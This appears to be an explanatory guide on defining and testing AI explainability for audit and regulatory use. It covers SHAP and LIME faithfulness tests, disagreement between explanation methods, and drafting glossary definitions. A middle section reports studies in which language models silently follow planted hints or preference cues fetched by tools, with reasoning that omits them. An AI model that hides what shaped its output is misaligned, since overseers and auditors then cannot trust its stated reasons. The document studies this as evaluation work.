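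### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The usual test is to change the factor named in the explanation and run the model again. To test the "round sum" sentence, an auditor could change the amount from £50,000 to £50,137, which is just as unusual for that account. The score stays at 70, so the explanation fails.

A common version of this test is erasure. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those inputs and measure how much of the output remains (sufficiency). For the entry that scored 70, SHAP ranks the unusual value first, at 35 points, ahead of the late posting at 25.

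| Test | Score from Model N | Score from Model P |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the unusual value | 20, no flag | 35, flag |
| Keep only the unusual value | 30, no flag | 45, flag |

Removing the unusual value lowers the score a lot under both models, so SHAP correctly identified the value as important. As with the clock error, though, the share SHAP assigns to it understates the drop under Model N. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree in this way. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for the job.

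Under Model P in the table, the flag remains if the tester removes only the unusual value. It also remains if she removes only the late posting, which leaves a score of 45. If she checked only the flag, she would conclude that neither feature mattered, although together they add 60 points. She therefore has to record the scores and remove features in combination as well as one at a time.

Changing an input can also produce one unlike anything in the model's training data. Innani and colleagues describe covering the part of a tissue image that an explanation highlights, to see whether the prediction of a tumour weakens. A blank patch does not look like tissue, so the prediction may change because of the patch rather than because the tumour is missing.

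They separate this test, which they call causal validity, from causability, which is whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically useful understanding. An explanation that highlights the edge of the slide could have causal validity but lack causability. It would still be a good explanation, because it would expose a problem with the model, which is relying on something irrelevant.

Some tests can overrate the methods they assess. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, builds its explanations by altering inputs, and many faithfulness tests also alter inputs. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that this similarity can inflate the scores. Reviewers most need faithful explanations when a model is wrong, but the paper also found that explanations tended to be less faithful for incorrect predictions,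 especially with LIME.

### When explanation methods disagree

An analyst without time for such tests may run a second explanation method and hope it agrees with the first. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

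The data scientists mostly ignored differences in the size of the numbers, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures.

Suppose one method ranks posting time first, value second and account third, and marks all three as raising the score. Another also ranks posting time first, but puts account second and value third, and marks the account as lowering the score.

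| Measure | What it compares | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same direction | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 2 of 3 |
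| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |

A supplier could truthfully report 100% agreement between these explanations by choosing the first measure, or 33% by choosing the third.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders.

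When explanation methods ranked the words in news articles by importance, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Results for images were mixed. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they ranked patches of a picture, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers also showed pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction to about 25 practitioners and academics, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Nobody had told them which explanation was more faithful, so this preference may reflect the method's popularity more than its accuracy.

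Disagreement between two methods does not prove that either is wrong, because they can measure different things. Under Model N, the unusual value has a Shapley share of 35, while removing it lowers the output by 50 points, and both figures are correct. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement across SHAP and LIME as evidence that an explanation is not a quirk of one technique, but notes that even when the two agree, the relationship the model has learned could be wrong.

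Even a single explanation method can give different answers when someone prepares the data differently. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Then, without changing the model, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. With three equally wide bands, everyone under about 41 was entered as 29.

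Kernel SHAP and LIME use random sampling, so Patel first measured how much their results varied between identical runs. Across six ways of forming the bands, SHAP's figure for age changed by well over that variation for between 45% and 94% of the 120 people, even though the model's prediction about them stayed the same. LIME's figure for age changed by more than its own variation in only two of the six, partly because LIME was less consistent from run to run.

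The model received different ages, so the change in the SHAP figures was not necessarily an error. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three stayed the same in the typical case. An auditor can therefore rely more on the finding that "value and posting time mattered most" than on a comparison of 25 points this year with 31 last year, unless she knows that the firm prepared the data the same way in both years.

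### Reasons written by a language model

SHAP at least works from the model's outputs by a fixed procedure, but when a language model drafts a report and adds "I reached this conclusion because...", the reason is just more text from the same model. It may describe what produced the conclusion, or it may only resemble what a competent person would write. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a system trained on explanations written by people learns to produce plausible explanations, which are not guaranteed to be faithful.

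Plausibility may still be some evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful. But the sample was small, and another language model judged the plausibility.

A simple way to test stated reasons is to plant an influence and see whether the model owns up to it:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
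2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. They read the model's written reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

This reverses the change test. The researchers already know that the hint changed the answer, and they check whether the hint appears in the explanation.

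The best-known early results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites that paper as finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model uses was a poor predictor of it. Models were least likely to acknowledge following an answer they treated as their own earlier one, and did so in 35.5% of cases. The equivalent in an audit would be a tool that repeats last year's conclusion and writes new reasons for it.

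DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge, but the scoring method also affects the result. Suppose a model writes, "A professor favours B. Working through the chemistry, I also get B." A scorer looking for any mention of the professor would count this as an admission, but one asking whether the reasoning depends on the professor would not. For hints of this type, Young's looser method gave 97.3% and the stricter one 53.9%.

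### What the newer models leave out

*Lie to Me* tested the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but most people who receive a report see only the answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with that hint.

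| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the answer would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in none of its 819 answers but in its reasoning 93% of the time. These figures are approximate because a word search can miss a paraphrase. Firms therefore have good reason to save the reasoning with the draft wherever the supplier makes it available.

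Suppliers often don't show a model's full reasoning. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that ran the hint test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) For all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. If a summary omits the hint, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

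Anthropic had written that its recent models used such hints too rarely for the test to work. The Redwood project found that all 30 models still followed wrong hints some of the time. The GPT-5.6 models did so more than most and rarely mentioned it. An automated system did much of the work, and the person who ran the project estimated about an 85% chance that all its basic conclusions are accurate.

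The same project found that models acknowledged following a correct hint less often than a wrong one. After the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes get right without a hint, the typical gap was 19 percentage points. So even when a model's answer is correct, the reasoning it shows may not be how it reached that answer.

There are signs of improvement. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected the model's next actions well. That is useful for supervising an agent, but a model can state its next step accurately without mentioning what influenced it. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those models, Mythos 5.1 showed less unfaithful thinking than Mythos 5.

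The experiment closest to drafting a report used cues about what the user would like to hear instead of exam hints. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in emails or notes that a tool fetched.

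All 15 models were 3 to 21 percentage points more likely to adopt the preference silently when it came through the tool. Preferences that a model had to infer from raw emails or notes were also usually less likely to appear in its reasoning than those stated in a plain summary.

The researchers then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted preferences from the user's own message more often, which is not an improvement.

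Gema and colleagues did not test audits, but a similar problem could occur there. A drafting tool might search the audit team's emails, find one in which the partner hopes to clear an item by Friday, and clear the item, giving plausible reasons from the ledger. An inspector could check for this by running the tool 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the tool cleared the item in 18 runs with the email and 9 without, the email had a large effect, whatever reasons the tool gave.

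### A citation, a reason and a cause

A drafted report can contain three kinds of support for a claim, and a reader needs to check each kind differently. Suppose a tool writes that a retailer has set aside enough money for unsold stock.

**A citation** points to something the reader can open and check, such as page 4 of the stock count. The reader also has to judge the source itself, because the model may not have. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared how four models treated sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones. For example, a survey of 20 customers can't find that 37% were satisfied, because each customer counts for 5%. The paper's score barely differed between the two kinds of source, by at most 0.03, whether or not the models reasoned first.

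**A supporting reason** is an argument for the conclusion, such as "the January sales cleared most of the old stock". If the sales records confirm this, it is a good reason no matter how the tool arrived at it. ISO/IEC's draft would call such a reason a justification.

**A causal account** describes what actually led the tool to its conclusion, which ISO/IEC's draft calls a rationale. For example, the tool may have copied the sentence from last year's file. The auditor can't learn this from the stock count or the sales records, but she can test it by removing last year's file and running the tool again.

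For a single conclusion, the first two are often enough. If the count is right and the old stock has gone, the provision is adequate even if the tool copied its answer. The cause matters more when the firm decides whether to use the tool on the next audit, because a tool that copies will be wrong the first year something changes.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can reassure people, even though it also gives them something to check. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, found in experiments that supposedly interpretable models can leave people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts were prone to trust explanations too much.

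Gastelum and colleagues found similar results in experiments with boxes drawn by a simulated tool, but those results are evidence about reliance on AI in general rather than explanations in particular.

An average score can hide this problem. Suppose reviewers check 100 drafted conclusions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusions accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
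| Wrong conclusions accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions by reviewers | 72 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In this invented case, a supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations raised reviewers' accuracy from 72% to 80%. But twice as many errors got through, because the reviewers had become more willing to accept everything. A firm that tests a tool should ask separately how many errors got through, because accepting a wrong conclusion in an audit usually does more harm than rechecking a right one.

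Explanations that improve users' decisions are not necessarily true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reasoned.

Explanations that people can probe may work better than ones they can only read. According to Afroogh and colleagues, Hoffman reviewed 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021 and found that interactive explanations helped users most in understanding an AI system, but were the least used kind. The entry-scoring tool could let the auditor change the posting time and watch the score change. She would discover Model N's 40-point drop in a few seconds, instead of having to take the 25 on trust.

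### What a reader can safely infer

| What the reader has | What she can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The points table that the tool actually uses | How the tool scores any entry | Whether high scores indicate fraud |
| SHAP shares for one output | Roughly which features counted most, compared with the chosen reference | What would happen if one feature changed |
| Several methods that agree | The result is probably not a quirk of one method | Whether the model learned a sound rule |
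| A factor that changed the output in a realistic test | The factor influenced this output | Whether other factors did too |
| A citation that she has opened | The source contains the statement | Whether the source is sound, and what the draft omits |
| A stated reason that she has checked against evidence | The conclusion has support | Whether the reason played any part in producing it |
| A stated reason that she has not checked | There is a claim to investigate | Almost everything else |

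The first row applies only if the word "actually" is true of the tool. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, so the reader should work out a few scores by hand and compare them with the tool's.

If a model discloses that an email influenced its draft, that is a good reason to investigate. The lack of a disclosure is much less informative. Suppose an email sways half of a tool's drafts, and the tool never mentions the email in the other half. If it discloses the influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with exam hints, a draft with no disclosure still has a 43% chance of having been swayed. At a 90% disclosure rate, close to the best in Young's test, the chance falls to 9%. Readers seldom know the rate for the tool they are using, and the rate for emails can differ from the rate for exam hints.

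## How can a guidance document fix working definitions?

Guidance writers can state what a supplier has to show before calling a tool explainable, and check whether different readers understand that statement the same way, though they can't say for every tool how often influences on its output go undisclosed.

To illustrate the steps, this section uses an invented tool that drafts building-safety inspection reports for a city authority. A surveyor visits a building and uploads photos and notes. A language model drafts the findings, such as a fire door wedged open. A separate rating model, which is a points table, gives each defect an urgency from 1 to 5. The surveyor corrects and signs the report, and an inspector from the national regulator later checks some of the signed reports. Many people would call the surveyor an inspector too, so the drafters of the guidance should first give each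 role its own name.

### List the decisions

A definition is useful only if it helps somebody decide something. The drafters therefore begin with a list of people and their decisions:

- The authority's technical manager decides whether to approve a new version of the tool. She needs test results for each type of defect.
- The surveyor decides whether to keep, change or delete each drafted finding. He needs to know which photo or note led to it.
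- The surveyor also decides whether to override an urgency rating, so he needs to know how the points add up.
- The inspector decides whether the signed report has enough support. She needs the version of the tool, the original draft and the surveyor's changes.
- The building's owner decides whether to make repairs or appeal. She mostly needs evidence about the building, such as where the defect is and which rule it breaks.

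Asking each group which explanations it would like is less reliable. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, describe a "why-not mentality" in which people tend to say yes when offered an explanation because they don't think of the drawbacks.

The list can also show that nobody needs an explanation. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three responses to a confused user: reply to the user, put an explanation in the software, or change the software to prevent the confusion. If surveyors keep asking why the draft calls the basement "floor 1", the authority should correct the floor numbers.

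### Three terms, one term or none

The next choice is which words to use. Three separate terms make sense when different people are responsible for different items on the list. Here the authority keeps the records, the developer chose the rating model, and the supplier of the language model affects how well the tool can give reasons. With separate terms, good records can't make up for missing reasons. However, many readers already attach other meanings to these terms and have to set them aside.

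A single umbrella term, as used in ISO/IEC's specification on explainability (TS 6254), suits readers who answer to several regulators with different vocabularies. But if the guidance requires only that the tool be "explainable", a supplier could claim to comply by providing a readable points table, even if the tool gives no reasons for its findings. Drafters who choose an umbrella term should number the requirements under it and make each one compulsory.

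The third option is to leave out all three words and write plain requirements, such as "each finding shows the number of the photo or note that led to it". Krishnan advises discussing goals directly, which supports this option, and plain requirements are the easiest to check. However, a reader whose contract mentions "interpretability" will not know which requirements apply. A list also covers only what its writers foresaw. If the supplier later adds voice notes, the requirement does not mention them, but a surveyor can still reason from the principle that he should be able to learn what led to each finding.

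It makes sense to write the requirements in plain language first, then add only the terms that readers will meet elsewhere. The city authority needs the terms "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" because the suppliers it buys from use all three.

### What each definition must settle

Software engineers have a template for part of this work. Köhl and colleagues proposed it in 2019 after noticing that people who demanded explainability often did not say clearly what they meant. As *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes it, the writer specifies the system, the target group, the context and the aspect that needs explaining. For the building tool, the writer could put, "The tool must be explainable to surveyors, when they review a draft, with respect to the evidence behind each finding."

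Chazette and colleagues objected that the template still left open what exactly needs explaining. Their own definition adds an explainer, who gives the audience information that enables it to understand. Despite the criticism, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still uses a version of the template as the top-level requirement from which all others follow. It also warns that any description of a system's context simplifies it. That is a reason to name one situation, such as reviewing a draft, rather than try to describe every way people might use the tool.

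The filled-in sentence is much better than "the tool must be explainable". But a supplier could still satisfy it with a convincing false reason, and an inspector would not know what counts as failure. A working definition therefore needs seven things:

1. **What the term is a property of.** This could be the whole tool, a model inside it, one output or an organisation. ISO/IEC (2025), in its transparency taxonomy (ISO/IEC 12792), separates the transparency of a system from that of an organisation. A public statement about why the authority bought the tool would belong to the second and tell an inspector little about the tool.
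2. **For whom.** "Surveyors" is an answer, but "stakeholders" is not.
3. **Which question it answers.** The question has to be a full sentence, because readers disagree about what "how" and "why" mean on their own.
4. **What it excludes.** The UK audit regulator's definition is a good model, since it contrasts explainability with understanding a model's inner mechanics.
5. **One example.**
6. **One near miss.** This is something a hurried reader would accept by mistake. It is often more useful than the example, because people rarely argue about clear cases.
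7. **The evidence that shows a tool meets it.** Someone has to be able to collect the evidence, and it has to be possible for the result to be bad.

Obaidi and colleagues offer a guideline for wording requirements, with ten properties drawn from eight publications, interviews with three developers and survey responses from 20 practitioners. Among other things, writers should use measurable terms, put one aspect in each requirement, and state who acts, what triggers the action and what should result.

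Survey respondents also ranked correctness highly, but the researchers left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. The drafters can check correctness only against their list of decisions.

A language model can help write requirements. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write a requirement by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with a tool based on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. All six wrote by hand first, so practice may explain part of the time saved. Eighteen developers who compared the results found no significant difference in quality.

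### How the ISO definitions changed in drafting

Definitions can change a lot during drafting, even when the drafters are careful. On 11 January 2023 the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held an afternoon workshop in London on two early ISO/IEC drafts, which became TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792. According to the Hub's *Event review*, 21 people from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities took part. They revised the draft definitions, and the Hub planned to send the result to the ISO/IEC working group after a round of online comments.

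The table compares the proposals in AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* with the specification that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September.

| Term | Workshop proposal, January 2023 | TS 6254, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Stakeholders have available "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about the system | Someone communicates appropriate information about the system to relevant stakeholders |
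| Interpretability | How easily and quickly a stakeholder can grasp the system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it works as intended and how inputs affect outcomes | No entry for the word alone. "Intrinsic interpretability" means that the model's structure or content shows its decision process intelligibly |
| Explainability (policy) | The ability to give stakeholders concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information beyond the results | A given human audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
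| Explainability (algorithms) | The system can correctly and promptly produce the reasons for its own behaviour, so that people can scrutinise it | The same single definition |

ISO/IEC's drafts do not record who asked for each change, so the workshop's influence is hard to judge. The changes themselves are still instructive.

The final definition of transparency replaces the workshop's five adjectives with one, "appropriate". The workshop's version would have been extremely hard to satisfy, because a comprehensive account of a language model is unlikely to be understandable to a surveyor. The participants noted that "full" disclosure might not be meaningful or accessible. The final version avoids this conflict but gives suppliers room to argue about what is appropriate. Obaidi and colleagues give "appropriate" as an example of a word to avoid.

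The two definitions of explainability became one narrower definition. Under the policy version, a supplier could have counted documents about the development process, or a basic course on algorithms for non-specialists, as explainability. Four adjectives had left open whether these qualified. The final text excludes them in one sentence, which states that explainability does not include transparency or AI literacy.

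The algorithms version required the system to produce its reasons "correctly". The final definition drops that word and also accepts justifications that played no part in the system's decision.

The workshop's definitions of interpretability and the algorithms version of explainability overlapped heavily, and both ended with "how different inputs could lead to different outcomes". An online commenter asked for a clear distinction. In his view, a model is interpretable if experts can predict its output fairly easily, while explainability concerns methods for analysing black boxes afterwards. Adam Leon Smith, one of the two experts who guided the workshop, agreed to pass this on but doubted that the prediction test would work in every case.

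ISO/IEC chose not to separate explainability from interpretability, acknowledging in its specification that "some circles" call the same concept interpretability. Yet the specification's title now contains both words, whereas the working title given in AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* included only explainability.

The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 also changed the verb in the definition of transparency. It attributed "communicated" to the basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, without noting a change. The published specification adds a note that ISO/IEC 22989 uses "made available". Merely posting test results online would therefore probably satisfy the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, though the draft implied otherwise. Anyone who borrows a definition should copy it from the original and mark every change.

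Two months after TS 6254, the same committee published ISO/IEC 12792. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, Serwano explained that the standard is meant to help people with different backgrounds understand each other by using the same terminology. The standard's introduction refers to stakeholders who "receive" information, while a later clause returns to "made available".

### A sample glossary

In the building authority's glossary, four short entries come first. The surveyor visits the building and signs the report. The inspector works for the regulator and checks the report. The tool is all of the software, including both models. The rating model is the points table that sets the urgency. The three main terms follow, each in fewer than 60 words:

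| | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Inspectors can get the records in the annex | Surveyors can work out urgency ratings by hand | Surveyors can learn what led the tool to a finding |
| Property of | The tool | The rating model | Each drafted finding |
| For whom | Inspectors | Surveyors | Surveyors |
| Question | What did the authority approve, and on what evidence? | How does the model turn defects into a rating? | What made the tool draft this finding? |
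| Excludes | Reasons for individual findings | Whether the rating is right | How the language model calculates |
| Example | An inspector gets the test results for the version used | Cracked stair, 3 points; only exit, 2; rating, 5 | "Photo 14 shows the fire door wedged open" |
| Near miss | A notice that AI drafted the report | A list of important factors | A true reason the tool never used |
| Evidence | The authority supplies every record within five working days | In 18 of 20 trials, surveyors calculate the tool's rating | In 18 of 20 trials, surveyors predict which photo's removal deletes the finding |

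The annex lists the approved version, the test results for each type of defect, the known limitations and the uses that the authority has ruled out. It also includes the original draft of each report and the surveyor's changes. ISO/IEC 12792 allows a system's documentation to refer to existing documentation of a model inside it, so the authority can cite the supplier's documents and add its own limits on use instead of describing the language model from scratch.

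Evidence for explainability needs the most care to collect. In each trial, a surveyor reads a finding and the reason given for it, then predicts which photo the tool relied on. A tester removes that photo and runs the tool again, several times if its output varies. If the finding disappears, the trial succeeds. A false reason should fail because it would point the surveyor to the wrong photo. An unclear reason should also fail, because the surveyor would not know which photo to pick. The testers should choose findings that only one photo could support, since a second photo of the same door would keep the finding in the draft after the first was removed.

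Surveyors may guess the right photo without the tool's reason because they can see the door in it. A second group should attempt the same trials with the reasons hidden. If that group does equally well, a score of 18 out of 20 is not evidence that the explanations help.

Twenty trials is also a small sample. If surveyors predict correctly 80% of the time in the long run, they have about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. If the threshold were 90 out of 100, that chance would fall below 1%.

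Readers who know the official definitions need to see how these ones relate to them:

| Term in the glossary | Closest NIST term (AI RMF 1.0) | Closest ISO/IEC term (TS 6254:2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency, but only for listed records | Transparency, but only for listed records that inspectors can get |
| Interpretability | Part of explainability | Intrinsic interpretability |
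| Explainability | Part of interpretability | Explainability, but only for rationales |

Interpretability and explainability are swapped in the NIST column. "Rationales" in the last row means reasons that actually affected the tool, which excludes the glossary's near miss. The table lists each document's edition because a later one may change how the terms match.

### Do two readers apply it in the same way?

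To test the glossary, the drafters write 30 short statements about the tool, intending ten for each term. Two reviewers who did not help write the glossary, a surveyor and an inspector, separately put each statement under one of the three terms. The drafters should not tell the reviewers that there are ten of each, because they could then sort the last few by elimination.

Suppose each reviewer uses every label ten times and they agree on 24 of the 30 statements, an agreement of 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If both assigned their labels at random, each would choose "transparency" a third of the time, so both would choose it for about 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the statements. The same applies to the other two labels, so the expected agreement is 3/9, or 0.33.

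Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70

The reviewers would agree on about 10 statements by chance, which leaves 20 more they could agree on. They agreed on 14 more, or 70% of those 20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on how evenly the statements are spread across the labels. If each reviewer had put 24 statements under transparency and three under each of the other terms, chance agreement would have been 0.66. The same 24 agreements would then give a kappa of only 0.41.

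A result from 30 statements is also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.49 to 0.91, and halving its width would take about 120 statements. The result is more useful as a warning about the contract than as a pass mark. If a contract had 30 requirements like these statements, the supplier and the inspector might disagree about what kind of evidence six of them need.

The two reviewers can agree with each other and still misunderstand the glossary. Both might put "the report says that AI drafted it" under transparency, although the glossary lists such a notice as a near miss. This shared mistake would count as agreement and raise the kappa. The drafters should therefore compare the reviewers' answers with their own and test the near misses in a separate round that includes the label "none of these".

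### Learning from the six disagreements

The disagreements are more useful than the score because each one points to something the drafters can change. In this example, the reviewers disagreed on these statements:

| Statement | Surveyor's label | Inspector's label | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority publishes the points table | Transparency | Interpretability | No entry covers access to the table | Add the table to the annex |
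| Surveyors can download the points table and use it by hand | Interpretability | Transparency | The statement makes two claims | Split the statement |
| The draft shows the points that each defect added to the stair's rating | Interpretability | Explainability | "Finding" has no definition | Define "finding" |
| A surveyor can see why the stair scored 5 | Explainability | Interpretability | "Finding" has no definition | Define "finding" |
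| The draft names the main factor behind the exit's rating | Explainability | Interpretability | "Finding" has no definition | Define "finding" |
| The tool shows how it found the wedged fire door | Interpretability | Explainability | The surveyor took "how" to mean interpretability | Add that "how" and "why" do not decide the label |

Half of the disagreements come from a word that looked too ordinary to define. The surveyor and the inspector could not tell whether a "finding" includes its urgency rating. The drafters can define a finding as "one defect, with its location and urgency rating." The reasons for the stair's rating then fall under explainability, and the method behind every rating falls under interpretability.

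The entry for interpretability should also change. Its meaning becomes "Surveyors can work out any urgency rating by hand", and it now excludes both access to the table and the reasons for a single rating. The revised entry still fits within 60 words.

Only one of the six requires changing the test rather than the glossary. The statement about downloading the table joins two claims with "and", which Obaidi and colleagues advise against in their guideline. But if the guidance contained the same sentence, the drafters would have to split it there too.

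Merging interpretability and explainability makes sense only if no decision on the original list depends on the difference between them. Four of the six disagreements were between these terms, so with only two labels left, the reviewers would agree on 28 of the 30 statements, chance agreement would be 0.56 and kappa would rise to 0.85. But the authority would lose a distinction it needs, since the readable points table does not show which photo led to a finding.

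The drafters should test the revised glossary with new reviewers and new statements. They revised it to resolve the six difficult statements, so success on those would show very little. Dropping the six statements would be worse, because agreement would rise to 100% without any improvement in the glossary.

### Faults that agreement can hide

Two reviewers can agree on how to apply a definition even when it is circular. If an entry reads "Explainability: the tool's ability to provide explanations", both will probably put every statement containing the word "explanation" under it. They will only be matching words, and they won't know whether a false explanation counts. The workshop's policy definition was mildly circular, since it defined explainability through "explanatory information". To find circular entries, a drafter can cross out the defined word and any related words, then check whether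 the rest still means something.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 avoids circularity by defining explainability through reasons, reasons through rationales and justifications, and those through information and decisions. But a long chain of definitions has its own risks, such as wrong cross-references. The entry for "decision process" mentions "outcomes" but gives the number of the entry for "output", a mistake that was already in the March 2025 draft. For the building tool, the outcomes would include all five possible ratings, while the output is what the tool returns. Somebody should check every cross-reference before publication.

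Synonyms for the defined terms tend to reappear after the glossary is finished, often because a different person writes the later chapters. If page 12 of the authority's guidance requires the tool to be "understandable", a supplier cannot tell whether this repeats the explainability requirement or adds a new one. The authority can fix this by searching the finished text for words such as "clear", "intelligible", "open" and "traceable", and replacing each one with a defined term or a plain requirement.

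A definition that doesn't name its audience leaves a more serious gap. TS 6254 refers to "a given human audience", so the people who apply it have to decide which audience, and their choice affects what counts as a good explanation. According to ISO/IEC, a developer needs an explanation of the system's characteristics, while an end user benefits more from an explanation of things she can understand and control. An explanation for the end user may even put being easy to understand ahead of being faithful to how the system works internally.

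That would serve a surveyor badly, because surveyors have to delete false findings and need to know what actually produced them. The sample glossary names surveyors for this reason. It gives owners no guarantees, however, so the guidance also needs a plain requirement that each report give the owner a description of the defect, its location and instructions for appealing.

Some standards, such as "The tool provides appropriate explanations where practicable", are so loose that no tool could fail them. Developers rated how easy it would be to implement the requirements that Obaidi and colleagues' software produced. The lowest-rated requirement was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It did not specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check the result.

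Drafters can look for this fault by imagining the worst possible tool, such as one that attaches the sentence "This finding reflects the evidence supplied" to everything it writes. This tool would pass a rule that every finding must have an explanation, but it should fail the photo trials, because that sentence doesn't help surveyors choose a photo. The drafters should also describe a realistic tool that would pass. If the guidance required surveyors to understand the language model completely, no tool that uses one would pass, and the authority would have to ignore its own rule or stop using such tools.
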